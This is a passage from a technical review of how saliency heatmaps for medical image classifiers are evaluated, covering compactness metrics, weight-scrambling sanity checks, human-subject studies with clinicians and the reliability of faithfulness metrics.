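Lower entropy means a more compact heatmap. The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, sorts the n absolute values from smallest to largest, v₁ to vₙ:

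Gini = Σ (2k − n − 1)·v_k / (n · Σ v_k), summed over k = 1 to n

It is 0 when all the values are equal and close to 1 when a single pixel out of many has all the weight. With only four patches, it can't exceed 0.75.

| Values for lesion A, ruler B, background C and D | Entropy | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 1.08 | 0.31 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |

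The heatmap in the top row gives all its weight to patch D, which has no effect on the model, yet it gets the best possible result on both metrics. The heatmap in the second row represents the formula fairly accurately but scores much worse. Neither metric uses the model or the image, so compactness may indicate how easy a heatmap is to read, but not whether it is correct. If a model uses evidence from across a whole breast or lung, a faithful heatmap should be spread out too.

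Compactness metrics don't capture visual simplicity very well. They don't account for where the pixels are, so a solid patch gets the same score as the same values scattered across the image. Klein and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and attention heatmaps scored as more complex than pixel-level heatmaps on three compactness metrics, despite looking more localised and less noisy. They suspect that the metrics work on tiny images but not on larger ones.

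Entropy also depends on resolution. If one cell of a 14 by 14 heatmap has all the weight, the entropy is 0. Enlarging each cell to 256 pixels raises the entropy to 5.5, while the Gini index stays at 0.995. An auditor comparing a coarse explainer with a fine one should therefore compute entropy at the same resolution for both, or use the Gini index. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) reports stability and compactness separately from faithfulness, so a heatmap is not credited as faithful just because it is compact.

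### Scrambling the weights

Everything a model has learned is in its weights. If scrambling them leaves the heatmap unchanged, the heatmap can't be reporting what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute heatmaps for a set of images with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and compute the heatmaps again for the same images.
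3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new heatmaps are to the originals.

The similarity measures were SSIM, a comparison of edge directions, and the rank correlation of both signed and absolute pixel values. A variant of the test scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. Another trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network.

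In a 2018 test that replaced trained weights with random ones, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they travel back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from these two methods hardly changed even when every layer was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model.

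In the integrated gradients heatmaps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signed rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outline to the method's multiplication of gradients by the input image. When they multiplied an image by random numbers instead, it was still visible in the result. An auditor who judged these heatmaps by eye could therefore mistake a randomized model's heatmap for a trained model's.

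### Objections to the test

These results led many researchers to distrust guided backpropagation, but later work found several reasons why a good explainer might fail the test and a bad one might pass it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that if a photograph contains a single centred object, even a random network may respond mainly to that object, so its heatmap should look like the trained network's. Yona and Greenfeld placed pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves of the picture for the random one. They conclude that guided backpropagation passes the randomisation test, and that the test may be too weak to separate explainers. Their evidence is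 mostly example heatmaps, but it is enough to show that the method's original failure depended partly on the pictures.

The measured similarity between heatmaps also depends on whether they keep their signs. Yeh and colleagues scrambled only the last layer of a ResNet-50 and measured the rank correlation between old and new heatmaps. The correlation was 0.17 for gradients and 0.18 for integrated gradients with signs, but 0.57 and 0.61 with absolute values. Many products display absolute values, so their users may see much less change than a signed test would measure.

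A more basic objection is that noise scores very well. Binder and colleagues prove that, among pairs of heatmaps that are not negatively correlated, uncorrelated pairs have the lowest expected SSIM. An explainer that draws fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did so well in 2018.

Scrambling from the top down also leaves much of the model's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain background, nothing computed from their output can respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the patch blank before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay dominant. When one set of signals is ten times as strong as another of the same size, the paper's formula gives the weaker set about a 3% chance of overtaking it under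 random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In a ResNet-34, scrambling one late layer left the raw class values strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap shouldn't have changed much.

When Binder and colleagues replaced image regions with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation beat plain gradients, the opposite of the ranking from scrambled weights. Several of them helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise is a proof and doesn't depend on that interest. They recommend using the scrambling test only to establish whether scrambling has an effect, not to rank explainers that pass.

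The outcome can also depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), one example compared several detectors, and a smoothed form of guided backpropagation failed on Faster R-CNN. A vendor who cites a published result showing that an explainer passed should therefore repeat the test on the model in the product. Researchers still use the original procedure despite the objections. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambles weights starting from the deepest layer and compares absolute rank correlations.

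### Two revised versions

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs. One, the smooth version, averages the heatmaps for 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and scrambles the weights from the bottom layer up. On research networks, this made gradient heatmaps look considerably less sensitive to the weights and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap between explainers narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains at most part of the original ranking.

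The efficient version drops the similarity measure. It scrambles the whole model at once and calculates how much more disordered the heatmap becomes:

efficient score = [H(scrambled) − H(original)] / H(original)

To compute H, the tester sorts the heatmap's values into bins and calculates the entropy of the share of pixels in each bin. This is a different entropy from the one that measures compactness. A positive result means that the heatmap became more disordered when the model did, which Hedström and colleagues expect of a faithful explainer. Their expectation is plausible but not logically necessary, and they note that the size of the object in the picture may affect the result.

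With this version, guided backpropagation moved ahead of plain gradients. A random heatmap ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings it still narrowly beat Grad-CAM. Hedström and colleagues also scored how consistently each version behaved under minor and severe disturbances. One of the revised versions came first in all 16 settings, but the revised versions' scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.74 out of 1, and many of the differences were small. Every real explainer they tested changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so all passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

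### Comparing a trained model with untrained ones

Heatmaps and several other kinds of explanation can look plausible for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 brain-scanning study that found "significant" activity in a dead salmon shown photographs of people, because the researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. An explanation should therefore count as a finding only if it clearly beats what the same method produces on networks with random weights.

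They propose a standard statistical test. The tester chooses a measure of fit, T, which for heatmaps could be the correlation between the heatmap's values and the actual effects of changing the input. The tester then calculates T for the trained network and for B randomised copies:

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. If a single random network matches the trained one, p rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

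The paper's experiments use language models and probes, which are small classifiers used to extract information from a network's internal layers. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of a trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. This is good evidence that guessing is too easy a standard for probes, but it doesn't show how often image heatmaps would fail.

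When applied to heatmaps, the test would give the worst possible result to an explainer that was perfectly faithful to every network. The explainer's correlation would be 1 for the trained model and for all 20 random ones, so p would be 21/21. Measuring every heatmap against the trained model would avoid this. If heatmaps from random networks predicted the trained model's score changes as well as the trained model's own heatmap did, the explainer would have added nothing.

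Méloux and colleagues think a more fundamental problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit a model equally well, in which case no amount of data will single one out. In the four-patch image, for example, the lesion and the ruler each support the score. They advise reporting all the explanations that fit in such cases. For a skin product, that would mean showing the ruler as well as the lesion.

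### A constant heatmap, an edge detector and pure noise

Three heatmaps that contain no information about the model show what each test can detect. One has the same value everywhere, one comes from an edge detector, and one is made of new random numbers each time. The last row of the table uses the version of the statistical test that measures every heatmap against the trained model.

| Test | Constant | Edge detector | Noise |
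|---|---|---|---|
| Stability after a small image change | Missed, perfect result | Usually missed | Caught |
| Entropy and Gini index | Caught, worst result | Usually missed | Usually caught |
| Original weight scrambling, with SSIM | Caught, similarity of 1 | Caught, similarity of 1 | Missed |
| Efficient version | No result, 0/0 | Caught, score of 0 | Usually caught |
| Comparison with random networks | No result | Caught, p = 1 | Usually caught |

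The edge detector is the most dangerous of the three because its output looks sensible. It traces the border of a mole, where a dermatologist would also look, and it may do well on localisation and, if the model relies on borders, even on deletion. Only tests that scramble the weights expose it reliably, and they require access that most clients don't have. A client can still run an edge detector on the same photographs and compare the results with the product's heatmaps. A close match is a reason to ask the vendor for a scrambling test, but it doesn't prove a fault, since some models do use edges.

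Some faults go undetected by every test in the table. Suppose a programming error makes the product show the heatmap for "harmless mole" beside a diagnosis of melanoma. That heatmap could be stable and compact, and it would change if someone scrambled the weights, because it depends on the model. But it explains the wrong output, and detecting this requires a faithfulness test that tracks the melanoma score.

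## Usefulness to the person reading the explanation

A heatmap can pass every test described so far and still not help a dermatologist. Testing whether it helps requires giving people a task and comparing how well they do it with and without the heatmap. Most such studies used research models or controlled reading sessions. One trial below tested a product, and one set of interviews concerns systems in daily hospital use.

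### Help that a tester can check

Four kinds of help are measurable because each task has a right answer:

| Task | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Predict the model's output from its explanations | Share of predictions that match the output (forward simulation accuracy) |
| Catch the model's errors | Share of wrong outputs rejected, and share of correct outputs accepted |
| Find a shortcut | Whether the person declines to recommend a model that relies on one |
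| Decide together with the model | Accuracy and time, compared with the person alone and the model alone |

A person who rejects every output catches every error, so a test of how well people catch errors must also measure how often they reject correct outputs. Researchers call rejecting correct outputs underreliance and accepting wrong ones overreliance.

Ratings of trust and satisfaction can't be scored as right or wrong. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether each heatmap gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and whether they trusted the classification. High ratings would show that the students found the heatmaps convincing, but people can also be convinced by a heatmap they have misread. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used heatmaps to judge which of two features,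 such as the picture and its caption, mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Predicting the model from its heatmaps

In early studies, heatmaps did little to help people predict a model's output. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people learn some of the features a network responds to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output for new images. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2017 experiment on a system that answers questions about pictures, in which heatmaps didn't improve people's predictions.

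Either the heatmaps were inaccurate for these networks or people couldn't use even an accurate heatmap. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using a simulated AI instead of a neural network. They generated curves that each contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. The simulated AI always classified the curve by that feature, so the researchers knew the correct explanation and could shift the highlighted region away from it by a set amount. Each of 200 participants saw explanations at one level of correctness, practised on 20 curves with feedback, and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

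| Overlap of highlight and true feature | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, and didn't fall meaningfully further at 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with 100% overlap, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, and 11 of those 23 couldn't name the rule they were apparently following. At 55% overlap, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

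The study used curves instead of images. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the poor highlights misled people or merely failed to help. It is still good evidence that a correct heatmap isn't enough. A heatmap marks where the evidence is, but the reader has to work out how the model uses it. In the four-patch image, the score stays at 0.9 when the ruler is covered, and a single heatmap can't show this. If the heatmap gives 0.3 to the ruler, a dermatologist would probably expect the score to fall to 0.6.

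### Finding a shortcut without a warning

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background always accompanied one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding this signal to other images made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. The task resembled one in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), in which participants played quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers.

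The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answers to whether participants would recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). TCAV, the method introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a class.

| Shown with the prediction | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
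|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works when the shortcut is unknown. This may slightly understate the value of heatmaps, since people without a warning rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one when they had heatmaps, and rated the two equally when they had none. But a one-point difference is weak evidence here, because among people with a warning and no explanation, the median rating was a point higher for the faulty model than for the sound one.

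Heatmaps also raised false alarms. On hand X-rays with a hospital tag, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. Structural similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the model that relied on the tag, but still 0.46 to 0.61 for the model that ignored it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed when a model relied on a blurred background.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes the more hopeful view that some explainers may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a computed measure of how well an explainer detects them, but a good score doesn't establish that a person would notice them. An auditor who asks dermatologists to look for shortcuts should therefore name the suspected ones, such as rulers and ink marks. The dermatologists also need photographs that contain each suspected shortcut, with heatmaps for the diagnosis it favours.

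### Diagnosis with and without explanations

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021), an early study of how well people and AI perform together, found that heatmaps helped people classify ImageNet photographs no more than seeing the most similar training images did. On the harder task of classifying dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the AI alone.

A recent trial on brain scans had a better result. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 125 participants from ten countries read 50 head CT scans three times, in separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes what appears to be the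 same trial, since published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices, mostly trainees and doctors from other fields, and the AI was right on 80% of the scans.

Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28) over reading without AI. For a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. Reading time fell by 1.8 seconds, which was not statistically significant. The factor of 1.84 overstates the effect of the annotations because it includes the benefit of the prediction itself and leaves out the scans on which the advice was wrong. Gaube and colleagues report that annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding, but their abstract gives no effect size.

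A model's predictions can make people much more accurate even without explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from images. The model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days before they saw any explanations. If the study had compared only "no AI" with "AI with explanations", its estimate of the explanations' benefit would have included those 7.8 days.

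The one product trial here has the same problem. Novak (2026) tested qER, which analyzes head CT scans and marks the location of what it finds. With it, 30 readers found 89.7% of critical abnormalities, up from 82.8% without it, while the share of normal scans they read correctly fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. The readers never saw the predictions without the marks, so the trial can't show what the marks contributed.

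Even if annotations were proven to help doctors, that wouldn't show that they were faithful to the model. A mark on a small bleed helps a doctor find it whether or not the model used that spot, and an outline drawn by a colleague might help just as much.

Whether people trust AI too little or too much seems to depend partly on how often the AI is wrong in the test. In the brain-scan trial, underreliance did more damage than overreliance, but correct advice was four times as common as wrong advice, so there were more chances to ignore it. *Calibrating Reliance*, with over 300 medical professionals, also found that people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) instead emphasizes overreliance. Where the AI had missed a finding, radiologists working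 without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. The AI had missed findings in 14 of the 60 test cases, far more than in ordinary screening. Neither study isolated the effect of explanations, but an audit of explanations also has to choose how many AI errors to include, and it should report underreliance and overreliance separately.

The effect of an explanation also depends on the reader's expertise. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that annotated advice on chest X-rays significantly improved the readings of internal medicine and emergency doctors, but those of radiologists only slightly. But Baer and colleagues describe a bird-identification study in which deliberately wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly for non-experts. For skin images, HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations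 in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) likewise reports that both benefits and risks varied with the user's expertise. A vendor's trial with dermatologists may therefore be weak evidence about a product sold to general practitioners.

### What radiologists say heatmaps give them

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about chest X-ray systems. The radiologists had each used such systems for four years, used them daily, and read about 31 chest X-rays a day. Several said they read the film and form a diagnosis before looking at the AI's output, then return to the film wherever the two differ.

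In this routine, radiologists use a heatmap mainly to find places worth a second look. They also use it to recognise familiar false alarms, such as nipple shadows and heart monitor wires. They wanted to switch it on and off over the original film, and to know which finding each coloured region belonged to. One complained that separate heatmaps for every tiny finding were annoying. An AI expert warned that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place.

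One radiologist said the heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". The remark assumes that the heatmap is faithful, which a radiologist can't check from the screen, and greater confidence doesn't mean greater accuracy. The interviews didn't measure diagnoses or compare reading with and without heatmaps. The participants had also used several systems and had no common example to look at. Their accounts are good evidence of how radiologists use heatmaps. To measure the benefit, a tester could record the diagnosis before the AI's output appears, after the prediction, and again after the heatmap. The tester should also record the time taken, since Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong cite a usability test in which AI added 14 seconds per report, largely because of time spent on heatmaps, although the increase was not statistically significant.

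### Whether computed metrics predict human benefit

Studies that measured both explanations' metric scores and their usefulness to people have mostly found little connection. Nguyen found that automatic heatmap metrics correlated poorly with the accuracy of people and AI working together. Baer and colleagues summarise two other image studies. In one, Colin and colleagues had people predict a model's outputs from heatmaps and found no clear link between people's performance and faithfulness metrics. On some datasets, people did worse with heatmaps that scored as more faithful. In the other, Kares and colleagues compared three explainers by computed metrics, people's ratings and people's performance, and found that the best explainer depended on the measure used.

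*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on tabular data about financial and health risks, including real transactions. The researchers tested eight versions of Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs by averaging the effect of adding each input to every combination of the others. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. Faithfulness and compactness metrics didn't predict which explanations people found clear or useful for decisions. No version made the reviewers more accurate than they were without explanations, but explanations consistently made them more confident.

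These results don't prove that faithfulness is irrelevant to users. If no explanation improves accuracy, a metric has almost no benefit to predict. The explainers in the image studies also differed in appearance and complexity, and often had similar metric values. People may have solved some of the tasks by looking only at the picture. The experiment with shifted highlights avoided these problems, and a large loss of correctness did hurt users. But it measured correctness as overlap with a known feature, which an auditor of a real model can't do, and nobody has established what deletion area corresponds to 70% overlap. A very poor faithfulness result is therefore a reason to expect trouble for users, but a buyer can infer almost nothing about users from a small lead over a rival explainer.

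### Should people have the final say?

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* argues that if heatmaps are supposed to help people understand a model, researchers must verify that they do. Sarpong and Commey observe that tests with domain experts on real tasks are rare, though they are often the most relevant to decisions. On this view, a buyer needs such a test, and a deletion result is at best a substitute for it.

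The opposing concern is that people judge explanations poorly. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people show confirmation bias when they accept a heatmap because it marks the object they expected, but still considers human evaluation useful for debugging. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians' own ratings of an explanation's usefulness didn't correlate with its influence on their decisions.

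This objection is strong against ratings and visual approval but much weaker against tasks with right answers. A radiologist who wrongly feels well informed will still get the diagnosis wrong, and the trial will record the error. But a heatmap can improve task results without describing the model. A trial can control for this with a third group that sees equally plausible marks from a source unconnected to the classifier, such as an edge detector or a separate program that outlines lesions. If that group does as well as the group with the product's heatmaps, the benefit comes from having marks to look at, and the manual shouldn't describe it as insight into the model.

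## Whether the metrics are valid and repeatable

An auditor who reports a deletion area of 0.34 assumes that the metric is reliable, meaning that measuring again would give much the same number. The auditor also assumes that it is valid, meaning that the number reflects faithfulness and not something else, such as how smooth the heatmap is. A metric can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too heavy. Testing validity properly requires a correct heatmap for comparison, and nobody has one for a trained network. The evidence on both reliability and validity comes from research models and synthetic tests, not from products.

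### Images as raters

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applies a reliability check from psychology to heatmaps. Psychologists can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they check whether different examiners who give the same tests get the same results. In the paper's analogy, the explainers are the tests, the images are the examiners (or raters), and the metric provides the marks. The tester uses these marks to rank the explainers on each image, then measures how well the rankings agree.

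The usual statistic for this is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. A negative value means they disagree systematically. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

Suppose a metric ranks three explainers on three images:

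| | Grad-CAM | RISE | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For rankings without ties, disagreement is the squared difference between two ranks. Comparing the images in pairs gives three comparisons per explainer, or nine in all. Four differ by one rank and the five others match, so the average observed disagreement is 4/9, or 0.44. To find the disagreement expected by chance, the tester pools all nine ranks and compares every possible pair. Of the 36 pairs, 18 differ by one rank and 9 differ by two, which gives (18·1 + 9·4)/36 = 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/1.5, or 0.70. If the whole order were reversed on image 3, alpha would be −0.19.

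Alpha can be low even when the metric is accurate. Suppose one explainer is more faithful on small lesions and another on large ones, and a collection contains equal numbers of both. A perfect metric would rank each explainer first on half the images, and alpha would be close to 0. The average can also be precise when alpha is low, because random differences between images largely cancel out over thousands of them. But a low alpha does mean that the average is a poor guide to the next image, which matters to a patient who receives only one heatmap.

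### The first reliability tests

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs and used all 10,000 test images to rank four explainers and an edge detector. Their metrics were AOPC, with either the most or the least important pixels removed first, and a faithfulness correlation based on removing single pixels. The highest alpha was 0.48, for AOPC with the most important pixels removed first. Alpha for the faithfulness correlation never exceeded 0.18.

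Even the alpha of 0.48 overstates how consistently real explainers ranked across images. The edge detector's low rank varied less than any explainer's rank did, and leaving it out reduced alpha to 0.37. A vendor could therefore raise alpha by adding a method that consistently ranks low to the comparison.

Tomsett and colleagues also compared versions of the same metric. AOPC removes the same pixels in the same order whether it replaces them with the average colour or with random colours, but the two versions' scores for individual images correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77. Removing the least important pixels first roughly reversed the ranking from removing the most important first. Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an illustration of what can go wrong, since they come from one model and one dataset.

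Psychologists also give the same test twice to see whether the result changes. Tomsett and colleagues considered this check irrelevant because their explainers and model always gave the same output for the same image. But RISE uses random masks, SmoothGrad adds random noise, and the metrics faithfulness correlation and maximum sensitivity usually rely on random samples. An auditor who uses any of these should repeat the measurement with a new random seed.

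### Mosaics of four photographs

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested heatmaps on images for which part of the correct explanation is known. Extending a method by Arias-Duart and colleagues, they arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from a target class and two from other classes. They used each explainer to generate a heatmap of the evidence for the target class. If the target is "tabby" and the other photographs show sports cars, importance assigned to the cats counts as correct and importance assigned to the cars counts as an error.

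Some explainers also produce negative values, which mark evidence against the class. Fresz and colleagues therefore divide the heatmap's values into four totals, ignoring the minus signs:

| | On photographs of the target class | On the other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive importance | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Negative importance | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

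From these they calculate the measures that researchers use for classifiers:

precision = TP/(TP + FP)

recall = TP/(TP + FN)

specificity = TN/(TN + FP)

Accuracy is the correct share of the total, (TP + TN)/(TP + TN + FP + FN), and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a heatmap for "tabby" has positive importance totalling 6 on the cats and 2 on the cars, and negative importance totalling 1 on the cats and 3 on the cars. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/7 = 0.86 and its specificity is 3/5 = 0.60. Random importance values, balanced between positive and negative, would give about 0.5 on each.

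Fresz and colleagues tested eight explainers on ResNet-50 and on VGG11, a smaller convolutional network, using three sets of mosaics. The first paired cats with sports cars, which are easy to tell apart, and the second paired two similar breeds of Swiss mountain dog. Each of these sets had 100 mosaics per class. The third had 10,000 mosaics covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each metric. Four of the explainers produce negative values, and the columns after the first precision column cover only those four.

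| Mosaics and network | Precision, all eight | Precision, four | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and cats, ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Cars and cats, VGG11 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Mountain dogs, ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Mountain dogs, VGG11 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
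| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet, VGG11 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The highest value, 0.98 for recall, comes from the dog mosaics, where the test is least likely to work. This is probably because the explainers differ in how much negative importance they assign. B-cos, a type of network designed to produce its own heatmaps, assigns almost none. Its recall is therefore close to 1 and its specificity close to 0 on nearly every mosaic, whether or not its heatmap highlights the right dog. The resulting ranking is highly repeatable but gives little indication of which heatmap is correct, so recall is reliable here but not valid.

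Fresz and colleagues conclude that their metrics are reliable in most cases. By the 0.65 standard, this is true for ResNet-50 on cars and cats, but only specificity meets it for VGG11 on the ImageNet mosaics. Some of the shortfall may come from the network. VGG11 included the main class among its five most likely answers for 59% of the ImageNet mosaics, compared with 87% for ResNet-50, and a heatmap can't locate evidence that the network failed to recognise. The choice of network also changed the results for individual explainers. LIME ranked first for average precision on ResNet-50 but fifth on VGG11.

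The method assumes that evidence for a class appears only in photographs of that class. This assumption fails for the dogs because the two breeds share most of their markings, so a heatmap that highlights both may be accurate. It could also fail for cats and cars, for example if the network associates sofas with cats and one of the cars stands in front of a furniture shop. Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter design by Rao and colleagues, which gives each part of the mosaic its own output layer so that the network can't use the other parts. This design enforces the assumption but changes the network under test.

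Mosaics also can't show whether a heatmap marks the right part of a photograph. A heatmap that highlights the sofa behind a cat gets full precision, as does one that marks a single pixel in the right photograph. The test is good at exposing explainers that ignore the class, such as an edge detector, whose precision would be about 0.5. Melanomas and harmless moles probably look alike, as the two dog breeds do, so auditors should expect the test to be much less informative for skin images than for cats and cars.

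### Synthetic scenes, removable parts and planted shortcuts

Computer-generated scenes can provide a more precise target for the heatmap than a quarter of a mosaic. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) describes a test that uses them, CLEVR-XAI. A network answers a question about a scene, and the tester checks whether the heatmap highlights the object the question is about.

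If a graphics program draws the picture, the tester can also delete part of an object and redraw the scene without it. FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-drawn birds, does this with parts such as beaks and wings. The tester compares the heatmap's value for each part with the change in the network's score when that part is missing. The tester doesn't have to fill the gap because the program draws whatever was behind the part. The altered bird can still differ from the network's training images, unless those included birds with missing parts.

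Planting a shortcut, such as a text tag or a coloured square, in ordinary images can create a test with a known answer. The results depend heavily on the shortcut used. Heatmaps usually highlighted the coloured square in the experiment by Bang and colleagues, but not the blurred background in the experiment by Adebayo and Muelly's team. A square is small and has sharp edges, so an explainer that detects it may still miss a diffuse cue, such as the lighting in one clinic's photographs.

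Known answers can also test the metrics themselves, as Domeniconi and colleagues did with coloured shapes.

Some direct evidence suggests that success on simple tests doesn't carry over to more complex models and data. Before their main experiment, Tomsett and colleagues generated images by rules so that they would know the correct heatmaps. They could do this only with very simple models, and the results didn't predict what they later found in more complex settings. Vandersmissen and Oramas likewise warn that artificial datasets are usually much simpler than photographs of real scenes.

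A generated scene often has a single feature that determines the label, but in a photograph of a lesion, the colour, border, texture and surrounding skin tend to vary together, and a network may use any mixture of them. The designer of a synthetic test knows which feature determines the label, but still has to check that the network learned to use it. Failing a synthetic test is therefore more informative than passing one. An explainer that misses a large ruler planted in the image probably can't be trusted to find a subtler shortcut, while one that finds it has passed only an easy case.

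### Agreement across many metrics

The largest comparison is LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues. It covers photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three network designs for each type of data. It examines 7,560 combinations of explainer, metric, network and dataset, using 326,790 heatmaps.

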